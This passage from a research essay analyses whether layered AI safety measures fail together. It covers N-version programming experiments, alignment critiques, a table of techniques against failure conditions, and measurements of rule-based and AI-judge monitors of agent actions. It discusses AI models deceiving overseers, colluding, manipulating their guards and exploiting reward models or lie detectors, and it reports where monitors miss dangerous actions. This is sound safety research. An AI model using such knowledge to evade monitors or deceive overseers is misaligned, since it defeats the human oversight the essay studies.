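The "cases" can be operating environments as well as inputs to a program. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the reasoning to other redundant systems, whose parts may be more likely to fail in some environments than in others. This is closer to comparing alignment proposals. A researcher who gives a method a 10 percent chance of failing is mostly expressing uncertainty about what future AI systems will be like, and usually doesn't mean that the method will fail on one request in ten. If some of that 10 percent is the chance that models become deceptive, and the other methods also work badly on deceptive models, then deception is a hard case for the whole stack.

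### The Knight-Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

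Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson traced some of these failures to specific mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. About half of all the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed turned up at both universities. When they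 asked the students which parts of the task were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. This is what we would expect if difficulty varies as Eckhardt and Lee describe.

The result started a long argument with Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and three former students. They objected that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise, that 200 tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a later UCLA experiment in which a more disciplined process had produced very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. They found no test of independence in the published papers on the UCLA experiment. They added that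 the UCLA experiment's 64-page specification fixed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than their own specification did.

The reply comes from one side of the dispute, so its replication evidence deserves more weight than its rebuttals. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities also found that failures weren't independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in that study and had helped develop its programs by a method close to the one used at UCLA. This makes it hard to blame the original result on careless students.

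Knight and Leveson's data show that N-version programming reduced failures on average, and they never concluded that it was useless. The average program failed about 700 times in a million, while a majority vote among three programs failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

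### Making the layers different on purpose

If separate teams find the same things hard, a designer could give them different methods. Littlewood and Miller generalised the earlier model to cover this in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each method now has its own difficulty function, so the joint failure rate of one program built with method A and another built with method B is:

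$$P = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two layers can do better than independent ones if the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the earlier example, suppose the second layer also finds a tenth of cases hard, but a different tenth. Each layer still fails 10 percent of the time, but the joint failure rate falls from 8.3 percent to about 0.2 percent, well below the 1 percent that independence gives. If half of each layer's hard cases are also hard for the other, the joint rate rises to 4.2 percent, more than four times the rate under independence.

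Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. The correlation was positive in data from the Knight-Leveson experiment. It was negative in data from another experiment in which the researchers had planted errors in the programs, a case Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. They still recommend using different methods when the methods are equally reliable. Their main practical conclusion is that designers have to measure the dependence between layers rather than assume a value for it.

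Designs that look different can easily fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of the Knight-Leveson experiment in which AI coding agents worked from the original specification. The experiment used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Even among programs written in different languages, 81 of the 146 pairs in which both programs failed at least once failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle.

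Voting among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence that the approach is useful. Most of the improvement comes from outvoting one bad program, which accounts for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times. Outvoting a bad program is still useful, because nobody knows in advance which one will be bad. Voting was much less effective against the mistake that many programs shared.

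A different vendor or programming language is therefore weak evidence that two safeguards are usefully diverse. Diversity is useful when different cases are hard for the second layer than for the first. This is more plausible when the layers work in different ways, and Yang found much less overlap between fixed rules and an AI judge than between two AI judges.

### When a weak layer beats a strong one

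Littlewood and colleagues describe a manager who wants two programs and can choose from four methods of producing them. Programs from two methods that are less reliable on average can fail together less often than programs from the two most reliable methods, if the less reliable pair fail on sufficiently different cases.

Suppose a developer has one layer that fails 10 percent of the time and can add one of two others. The first candidate fails 50 percent of the time, independently of the existing layer. The second fails only 10 percent of the time, but it misses nine-tenths of the cases that the existing layer misses. Adding the first gives a joint failure rate of $0.1 \times 0.5$, or 5 percent, while adding the second gives $0.1 \times 0.9$, or 9 percent. Ranking the candidates by their individual failure rates would therefore select the one that removes less risk.

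A new layer's value depends on how often it fails in the cases that the existing layers miss. Following Alotaibi and Ahmed, we can write the amount of risk that a second layer removes as:

$$p_1\big(1 - \Pr(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails})\big)$$

The weak candidate fails on 50 percent of the cases that get past the existing safeguards, and the strong one fails on 90 percent. An independent layer would have to fail 90 percent of the time to be as poor a choice as the strong candidate. Developers can estimate this conditional failure rate by running a candidate on cases that got past their safeguards, if they have found enough of them.

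Yang's measurements include a layer almost that weak, a list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 86 percent of the dangerous actions. When added to sets of three AI judges, the list caught two or three actions that each set had failed to stop, if referring an action to a human counts as a miss. If a referral counts as a catch, the list added nothing to most of the sets. A much better set of rules caught between 17 and 28 more when referrals count as misses. So a weak layer can add something, but a strong one that fails in different cases adds much more.

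The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A filter that blocked half of all requests at random would reduce the joint failure rate from 10 percent to 5 percent, as the weak candidate does, but it would also block half of all harmless requests. False alarms accumulate as layers are added, because any one layer can block a request. If ten layers each wrongly block 5 percent of harmless requests, independently of each other, the chance that a harmless request gets through is about 60 percent, which is given here correctly by the expression that Millidge printed, $(1-0.05)^{10}$.

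## Do alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

Layers protect least when the same few cases are hard for all of them. In a comment on *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment*, John Wentworth wrote that most alignment ideas fail in roughly the same cases and for roughly the same reasons, because the same few subproblems defeat most plans. Wentworth gave no examples but referred readers to the "core problems" in *AGI Ruin*, an essay Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted in June 2022.

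### The problems that most plans have in common

Several of Yudkowsky's problems arise because developers have to train an AI in safe conditions. They can't let it cause a catastrophe in order to teach it not to. They have to train it while it is too weak to do much damage, then hope that its good behaviour lasts once it is stronger. Some problems may not appear until then, and a fast gain in capability could make many of them appear at once.

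Wentworth puts the most weight on the difficulty of giving an AI any particular goal. Training rewards outward behaviour, which a deceptive AI can imitate. A model that learns its raters' judgments perfectly also learns their systematic errors. RLHF, feedback from other AI systems and debate all turn a judgment of an output into a reward, so an output that fools the judge can defeat all three.

Yudkowsky also expects capabilities to generalize further than alignment. A false belief causes a model to make bad predictions, so training corrects the belief. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the reward in every training case but differs from it elsewhere.

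Nate Soares, also of MIRI, reviewed about a dozen research plans in 2022, focusing on this last problem. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities suddenly generalize far beyond its training while its alignment does not, and concludes that most of the plans don't address it.

One of the plans, which addresses the problem in ARC's diamond puzzle, is to train a reporter that reveals what an AI knows. Soares objects that after a sharp left turn, the AI may gain abilities from something other than training, as people did from culture, and developers could then no longer easily correct it through training. Its concepts may also change too fast for the reporter to follow. If the reporter did keep up, it would have gone through its own sharp left turn, and someone would have to keep it honest through that. Soares makes the same objection to training AI systems to be truthful.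 The two proposals use different methods but need the same missing step, which is the pattern Wentworth describes.

Soares credits some research with attacking the problem, including interpretability if its goals become more ambitious, some work at MIRI, and Wentworth's search for concepts that any capable mind would use. Soares was mildly surprised by how many plans were relevant to it. With a hundred "pretty-uncorrelated agendas" as good as Wentworth's, Soares would think the odds might be favourable. That is an argument for trying many methods in the hope that one works, but Soares complains that the field has too few that differ in the way that matters.

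These three critics' views are only partly independent. Wentworth cites Yudkowsky, and Soares and Yudkowsky worked at the same institute and share a theory of how AI will develop. All three rely on arguments rather than measurements. Soares also warns that the review's dialogues are with imaginary versions of the researchers and probably misrepresent some of their plans.

The value of stacking alignment methods depends largely on how likely a sharp left turn is. If the chance is 30 percent and every current method would fail after one, then any stack of current methods has at least a 30 percent chance of failing. If the chance is 1 percent, that minimum falls to 1 percent, and stacking can reduce the risk much further.

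### Does a combination keep its parts' guarantees?

DragonGod answered Wentworth with the conjecture that a well-constructed combination keeps every guarantee of its parts. Let $F_i$ be the set of conditions in which method $i$ fails to keep a system safe. If DragonGod is right, a combination of $n$ methods can fail only in conditions that belong to every one of these sets:

$$F_1 \cap F_2 \cap \dots \cap F_n$$

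This doesn't answer the objection, because Wentworth claims that the intersection is large. A subproblem that no method can solve belongs to every $F_i$, so it stays in the intersection however many methods we add. Under the conjecture, a combination is only guaranteed to be as good as its best method, and Wentworth doubts that any existing method handles the hard cases.

DragonGod's definitions also leave out the main reason for having a backup, which is that real protections sometimes fail. In the same discussion, DragonGod calls a part redundant if a smaller combination already has all the same guarantees, and says that useful combinations contain no redundant parts. By that standard, a car with a working foot brake has no use for a handbrake. That would be right if the guarantees were perfect. Nardo replied that developers should deploy the largest combination that is still competent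 enough to be useful, rather than the smallest one that is safe.

We therefore need to distinguish coverage from redundancy. A set of layers has coverage if at least one of them works under each condition that might arise. It has redundancy under a given condition if at least two work, so one can fail unexpectedly without leaving the system unprotected.

DragonGod had a better reply elsewhere in the thread, which was that many safeguards don't require anyone to give the AI the right goals. Boxing, quantilization and penalties for large impacts are meant to limit the damage from an AI whose goals are somewhat wrong, so they avoid the subproblem that Wentworth stresses most. But Yudkowsky expects boxing to work only on relatively weak AI, because a strong one could manipulate the people guarding it. If so, boxing and RLHF both fail on very capable systems, and combining them wouldn't protect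 against those systems even though the two fail for different reasons.

### Seven techniques under seven conditions

Dung and Mai tried to work out which techniques fail under which conditions, a question that they believe nobody had treated at length before. They released a preprint in October 2025 and published the conference version in July 2026. Their seven techniques are:

- **RLHF**, which trains a model on human judgments.
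- **AI feedback**, in which another AI applies written principles to judge the model's outputs.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization**, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- **Debate**, in which AI systems argue before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering**, which finds patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
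- **Scientist AI**, a design that explains and predicts but doesn't act.
- **Iterated amplification**, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI helpers, and the combined work is used to train a stronger AI.

Researchers observed emergent misalignment when a model they had fine-tuned on the narrow task of writing insecure code also behaved badly in many unrelated areas.

In the table, a cross means the condition gives the technique a non-negligible chance of failing, a tick means it doesn't, and a question mark means Dung and Mai consider the answer unclear. A dagger marks an entry that their written reasoning contradicts.

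| Condition | RLHF | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay a safety tax | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ?† | ✓ |
| Strong deceptive alignment appears early | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓† |
| AI systems collude | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ? | ✓† |
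| Emergent misalignment arises | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Checking a task isn't much easier than doing it | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Alignment training generalizes dangerously | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |

A cross can mark different weaknesses. RLHF has a cross for extreme capabilities because people can't judge work far beyond their own ability. AI feedback might scale further, but nobody has shown that it works when the judge is much weaker than the model it judges, so a sudden jump in capability between generations could break it. Debate has a cross because, at some level of capability, people might follow the arguments no better than gorillas would follow a human debate.

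The ticks vary even more in the strength of the reasoning behind them. Representation engineering has one for emergent misalignment because earlier research linked the effect to recognisable patterns inside the network, which the technique could probably target. Debate has one for deceptive alignment because mathematical results show that honest strategies succeed under idealised assumptions. Dung and Mai say that debate can uncover deception "if successful", so giving it this tick assumes much of what a developer would want to find out. Scientist AI has several ticks because it is supposed to have no goals of its own, and so no motive for deception. But it is uncertain whether a very capable system can stay like that.

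The clearest result is that the techniques with a low safety tax (RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization) are all marked as failing under the same five conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization are also marked as failing under a sixth, collusion. According to these entries, adding them to RLHF would not cover any new conditions. All three would work if developers refused to accept a safety tax, but RLHF was never at risk of going unused for that reason.

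Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the usual process of pretraining and fine-tuning, which all three techniques share. The techniques need few extra resources because they fit this process, and they have its weaknesses for the same reason. Representation engineering also fits the process, but it has crosses for only two conditions. So a technique can need few extra resources without sharing all the others' weaknesses, at least if it works on a model's internal activity rather than on judgments of its output.

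### Where the text and the table disagree

The table gives amplification ticks for deceptive alignment and collusion. But in the text, Dung and Mai say that the AI systems working on different subtasks may deceive people or collude with each other. They later name debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that early deception doesn't threaten, which excludes amplification. If the text is right, amplification should have four crosses rather than two, and it isn't among the techniques with the fewest failure modes, contrary to what they claim.

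They conclude that extreme capabilities are a failure mode for Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark there. They also write that representation engineering is prone to deceptive alignment but not to several other conditions, including dangerous generalization. Yet the table has a cross for dangerous generalization, and their detailed discussion calls it a key failure mode because training with the technique might teach a model to deceive more effectively. They describe representation engineering as low-cost in one place and as having a moderate safety tax in another.

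The October 2025 preprint and the July 2026 conference version contain the same table, which disagrees with the text in the same places. These disagreements don't affect the result about the three cheap techniques, whose entries all match the text, but they matter for any plan to combine the other four.

### Debate with representation engineering

Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering because the pair "prevents almost all failure modes". One usually works where the other fails. They credit debate with handling deceptive alignment, and representation engineering with handling extreme capabilities, collusion, emergent misalignment and tasks that are hard to check.

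The pair covers those five conditions without redundancy. Only one technique still works under each, so the system is only as safe as that technique. For example, if representation engineering fails in 10 percent of cases when tasks are hard to check, debate can't lower that rate, because it has already failed under that condition. Neither technique has a tick for dangerous generalization. The two could back each other up only when developers are unwilling to accept a safety tax, and even there debate has a question mark.

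One failure condition can also make another more likely. Early deceptive alignment would threaten representation engineering and leave the system dependent on debate, which fails if the debaters collude. Deceptive models seem more likely to collude than honest ones because they already have something to hide, so early deceptive alignment could cause both techniques to fail.

Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair in the table with at least one tick in every row. Dung and Mai note that a Scientist AI might serve as a guardrail for another system, however that system was built, so the two might be used together. But if developers won't pay for Scientist AI, only representation engineering remains, and dangerous generalization can defeat it.

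Two conditions together threaten all seven techniques. Scientist AI and amplification have crosses for the safety tax, and the other five have crosses for dangerous generalization. We can easily imagine a competitive industry that won't pay for safer designs, and nobody yet understands well why models generalize as they do. This combination is more worrying than any single condition, because every row of the table has at least one tick.

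### What the crosses can't measure

Knowing that two techniques can fail under the same condition isn't enough to work out how often they fail together. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that models become deceptive early, and that two techniques can fail only if that happens. If deception makes each fail half the time, and they always fail together, the joint failure rate is 10 percent. If they fail independently, it is 5 percent. If they fail independently and one of them fails only 5 percent of the time with deceptive models, it is 0.5 percent. Both techniques might get a cross for early deception in all three cases.

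Counting crosses also treats the conditions as equally likely, which they aren't. A technique with one cross for a likely condition could be worse than a technique with four crosses for unlikely ones. The safety tax also differs from the other conditions, because a high tax stops developers from using a technique at all, while the others can make it fail during use.

Dung and Mai chose conditions general enough to affect many kinds of technique, so the large overlap they found isn't surprising. They left out failures specific to one technique, such as debate failing because people find falsehoods as persuasive as truths. This is a sensible way to look for common causes, but it can't tell us what share of all failures have one. They also considered only techniques that shape the model through its training or design, not monitoring or safety evaluations. Their analysis therefore supports Wentworth's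 objection for the most common training methods, but doesn't test Google DeepMind's hope that access controls and monitoring will work when training has failed. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory and expect later evidence to revise it.

### Helper models with the same weakness

RLHF has a tick for collusion because people provide the feedback. But the model usually trains against a reward model, whose mistakes it can exploit without collusion. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, generalizes this problem. Most alignment plans use a helper model to train or check the main one. If every machine learning system is vulnerable to adversarial inputs (inputs optimized to cause a mistake), all these plans share a weakness.

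FAR.AI rated the risk of each kind of plan by asking whether the main model could exploit its helper and whether it had an incentive to. It rated RLHF and debate as high-risk because their training directly rewards the main model for getting a good score from the helper, even if the score is undeserved. Imitating human examples is safer because the training pushes the model only to match the examples, but a model trained this way reaches roughly human ability at best.

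FAR.AI rated amplification as medium risk. In the version it considered, a model answers hard questions by putting easier ones to copies of itself, so it has an incentive to avoid questions that would make the copies fail. But it may be able to predict its own weaknesses well, and one bad answer could spread through the rest of the work. FAR.AI rated tools that only inspect a finished model as low to medium risk, because training doesn't reward the model for fooling them. The risk rises if a company adjusts the training and tries again after a failed inspection, since each attempt is another chance to produce a model that passes without being safe.

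The strongest evidence for the argument came from the board game Go, where programs play far better than people and train specifically to beat opponents. The FAR.AI researchers trained an adversary with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, one of these programs, and it won 97 percent of its games against one version of KataGo. Without further training, the adversary beat two other Go programs only about 3 percent of the time. But a human player on the team adapted the adversary's strategy after a few games and often beat one of them. The programs shared a weakness, but the attack had to be changed to exploit it reliably.

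FAR.AI favored developing alignment methods that work even with vulnerable helpers, because it expected slow progress on removing the vulnerability. It gave only a 20 percent chance that anyone would solve the problem before AI transformed the world. Later work on Go supports its caution. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses, including repeated training against adversaries and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one.

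The results for language models are less discouraging. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mainly on classification tasks. Without safety training, larger models weren't consistently harder to fool. When attackers and defenders both doubled their computing power, the attackers gained an advantage, but it shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, defenders of large enough models could have the advantage.

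Training can also fix particular weaknesses in the helpers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward models became more resistant to attack over several rounds of training on adversarial examples. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes AI judges as vulnerable across model families, but also reports near-zero false positives for reward models trained on examples of one kind of attack. Helpers that read a model's internal activity can be fooled too. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), one such lie detector mostly tracked whether an answer was true, but it also relied on misleading cues, and the researchers were able to fool it with an input written by hand.

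Two vulnerable techniques won't necessarily fail together, because an input that fools one may not fool the other. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that even reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. This makes it risky to rely on a single reward model, but it also makes a second one more useful. However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

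In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim, using ordinary rather than adversarial claims and 15 models from five families. For each model they also trained probes, simple classifiers that judge a claim from the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, errors were positively correlated for every pair of models on every dataset. The average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only slightly, from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

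Changing the model family has a small effect because it reduces only the part of the joint error that comes from correlation, unless the new model is also more accurate. Probes shared fewer errors than the models' written answers (9.1 percent against 13.3 percent, after Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for how often each accepted a claim). Nearly all of that improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. But these figures compare probes with probes and answers with answers, so they don't measure how often a probe would catch a false claim that a model reading only text had accepted.

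## How often do real safeguards fail together?

To learn how often one safeguard catches what another misses, researchers have to run both on the same cases. Yang did this in October 2026 for two kinds of check on AI agents. An agent with access to a company's systems can delete a database with one command, so developers often check each action before it runs. The first kind of check was a set of 174 rules that each look for a pattern in the text of the proposed action. The second was an AI judge, a language model that reads the same text and decides whether to allow the action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person.

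The test used 1,119 actions with known correct verdicts, including 560 that a good check would block. Two of the four judges each missed 10.5 percent of those 560. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1 percent of the time, but this happened 5.2 percent of the time, almost five times as often. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent, more than either of these judges. But the rules and one of the judges both missed the same action 1.3 percent of the time, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent.

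### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts each result into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", which is how many independent layers would produce the same joint failure rate. Setting the product rule's $g^n$ equal to the observed joint failure rate $P$ and solving for $n$ gives:

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}, \qquad g = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k)^{1/k}$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the failure rates of the $k$ real layers, and $g$ is their geometric mean. The two judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions, and both missed the same 29, so:

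$$n = \frac{\ln(29/560)}{\ln(59/560)} = \frac{-2.96}{-2.25} \approx 1.32$$

The second judge therefore added about a third of an independent layer. The rules and a judge together were equivalent to 2.06 independent layers, slightly more than two because both missed the same action slightly less often than they would have if they failed independently.

A second layer that adds nothing can still score above 1. This happens when it misses everything the better layer misses and more, because its higher failure rate raises $g$. The effect is large for very weak layers. The list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86 percent of dangerous actions, would score at least 1.83 with any of the judges even if it caught nothing they missed. Its actual scores of 1.91 to 1.97 are therefore no evidence that it is nearly independent of them.

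The table gives the lowest possible score for each combination alongside the measured one. It counts a referral to a person as a miss.

| Layers combined | Lowest possible score | Measured score | Score if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges from one vendor | 1.05–1.15 | 1.22–1.32 | 2 |
| Two judges from different vendors | 1.02–1.17 | 1.34–1.44 | 2 |
| Three judges from one vendor | 1.13 | 1.46 | 3 |
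| All four judges | 1.13 | 1.65 | 4 |
| The rules and one judge | 1.01–1.09 | 1.86–2.09 | 2 |

All four judges together missed 19 of the 560 dangerous actions. The rules with any one judge missed between 7 and 14.

### Accuracy and vendor as guides

A layer's individual accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. With referrals counted as misses, the rules missed 13.9 percent of dangerous actions and the average judge missed 13.3 percent, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the rules. But across Yang's four sets of three judges, the rules caught 86 of the actions that a set had missed, while the judge left out of the set caught 22.

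Upgrading the rules had the opposite result. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the number of actions the rules missed by a fifth, but caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed. Nearly all the newly caught actions came from one part of the data, where all four judges had already caught every one. A developer who tested only the rules would have recorded a clear improvement, even though the rules and judges together were no safer on these cases.

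Using judges from different vendors helped little. Three of the judges came from one vendor, and the table shows slightly higher scores for pairs that included the fourth. But nobody had recorded that judge's model version or the date of its verdicts, so other differences could explain the gap. Yang therefore tested a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions and kept full records. Its pairs with the other judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34, and Yang reports no advantage from mixing vendors.

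Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on whether a dangerous action referred to a person counted as caught or missed, each time in favour of the judge that referred the most. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. If those referrals count as catches, it missed 1.4 percent and was easily the most accurate judge, but if they count as misses, it missed 9.8 percent and was ordinary. The right choice depends on whether a person is available to handle the referrals, and the study had no data on that.

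### No proof that the rules are independent

In this test, the rules came close to failing independently of the judges, but Yang could not establish that they did. Very few actions got past both the rules and a judge, so the data were compatible with a wide range of relationships. The odds ratio compares the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed with the odds that it misses one the rules caught, and a ratio of 1 means the misses are unrelated. Yang's criterion, set in advance, required the whole plausible range of the ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairings of the rules with a judge met it, and for one the range ran from 0.31 to 10. All four met a looser criterion, but so did two judges whose misses were plainly related, so Yang rejected it as a test of independence.

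The data also favoured the rules, because all the actions came from the project that had built them. Its developers had tuned the rules on some of the actions and added new rules after seeing others. On the remaining set, which covered areas such as cloud security that the rules weren't written for, the rules missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions, and combining them with a judge did better than using two judges in only one of twelve comparisons. On risky code collected by another team, where every layer missed most cases, the pairs of rules and judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, though pairs of judges were still much closer to complete overlap.

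A study of medical agents supports combining rules with AI judges, although its test favored the rules. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct records of agents working with patient data and planted one error in each copy, such as a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory check. A rule-based checker caught 71 percent of the 416 faulty records, a majority of six AI judges caught 87 percent, and the two together caught 97 percent. If the checker and the judges had missed errors independently, together they would have caught about 96 percent. But the checker verified patients, doses and required laboratory checks, much the same things Ghafouri altered. Real errors might not match its rules as well.

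The medical study also found that layers can fail together simply because they all lack the information needed to catch an error. An agent that skips a laboratory check may still give the same final answer. When Ghafouri showed the judges only that answer, they couldn't tell these faulty records from correct ones, and adding more judges with the same information wouldn't have helped. The judges did far better when they could also see the agent's actions and the data it had received.

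Adding a safeguard that works differently doesn't always help much. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares an AI judge with a simple text classifier at spotting agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. The correlation between the two was 0.41, far above the near-zero correlations that Yang found between rules and judges. They caught partly different failures, but combining them only raised the chance of ranking a false success above a true one from 83.4 to 85.5 percent. This may be partly because the judge was weak. When each method flagged 5 percent of the cases, the classifier found 51 percent of the false successes and the judge found 6 percent.

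### Three meanings of "failing together"

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards against harmful requests to a chatbot in August 2026. They argue that "failing together" can mean three things:

- **Shared weak spots:** the same requests get past two safeguards when researchers test each one separately, with different prompts.
- **Shared misses:** two safeguards fail on the same prompt.
- **Failure of the assembled stack:** a harmful request gets past all the safeguards as they actually run together.

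The two-layer formula describes shared misses, which are inputs that get past both safeguards. Two safeguards can have the same weak spots and still catch each other's misses, because a prompt that gets past one may not get past the other. Shared weak spots are easy to confuse with shared misses. In an earlier version of their work, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured shared weak spots but described them as failures on the same inputs. Neither measurement predicts how the safeguards will perform together, since one safeguard can change what the next one receives.

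Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether safeguards fail on the same requests, using 100 harmful ones. Excluding the strongest safeguard, a separate AI model that classifies requests and answers, the correlations between failures ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 across 15 pairs of safeguards. These correlations alone are not good evidence that the safeguards have the same blind spots, because when the test was repeated on the model with no safeguard at all, the results of two runs had an average correlation of 0.620. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded this control, none by more than 0.026. The three estimates averaged to get the control differed by as much as 0.094, so no pair clearly exceeded it.

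The safeguards still tend to fail together, since a correlation of 0.6 is far from zero, but the particular safeguards in each pair don't explain the overlap. Much of it comes from the requests, some of which draw a harmful answer from the model far more easily than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the unprotected model failed on each request, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71 percent. On a second, more cautious model, the same adjustment reduced the correlation by only 34 percent.

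Low correlations can also mislead, because a safeguard that rarely fails has few failures that could coincide with another's. Pairs that included the strongest safeguard had correlations of 0.11 or less, but it let through only 3 percent of the requests in this test, so the low correlations are weak evidence that it works very differently from the others.

To measure shared misses, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all seven safeguards the same 800 prompts. Two safeguards had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the model's own answers. Four of the seven left the model's answer unchanged on at least 770 prompts. A researcher who hadn't also run the unprotected model might have concluded that these safeguards shared a blind spot, when they rarely changed the model's answers.

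The assembled stack did worse than the separate tests suggested. Without the strongest safeguard, the other six together let through 57 percent of the harmful requests. When those six were tested separately, the best let through 65 percent, and all six failed on the same 47 percent of requests. Combining them therefore improved on the best of the six by less than half as much as expected. Four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did no better than the stronger safeguard in each pair. On the second model, the six together let through 6.3 percent, compared with the 1.3 percent expected from the separate tests.

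Multiplying the six failure rates would have predicted about 14 percent, which is much further from the truth. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to 74 percent of the requests, and five of the six safeguards made no measurable difference, so their failure rates were roughly the model's own. Multiplying all six rates therefore counts the model's own refusals six times.

### Language models make the same mistakes

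Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when they aren't acting as judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

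Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. When one model grades another, a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports a similar bias on free-text answers. Nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the graded models' accuracy. The paper also reports that when a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes.

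Similar mistakes greatly reduce the value of a panel of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth:

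$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With $\bar\phi = 0.391$, a panel of any size is worth at most $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority answer was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel.

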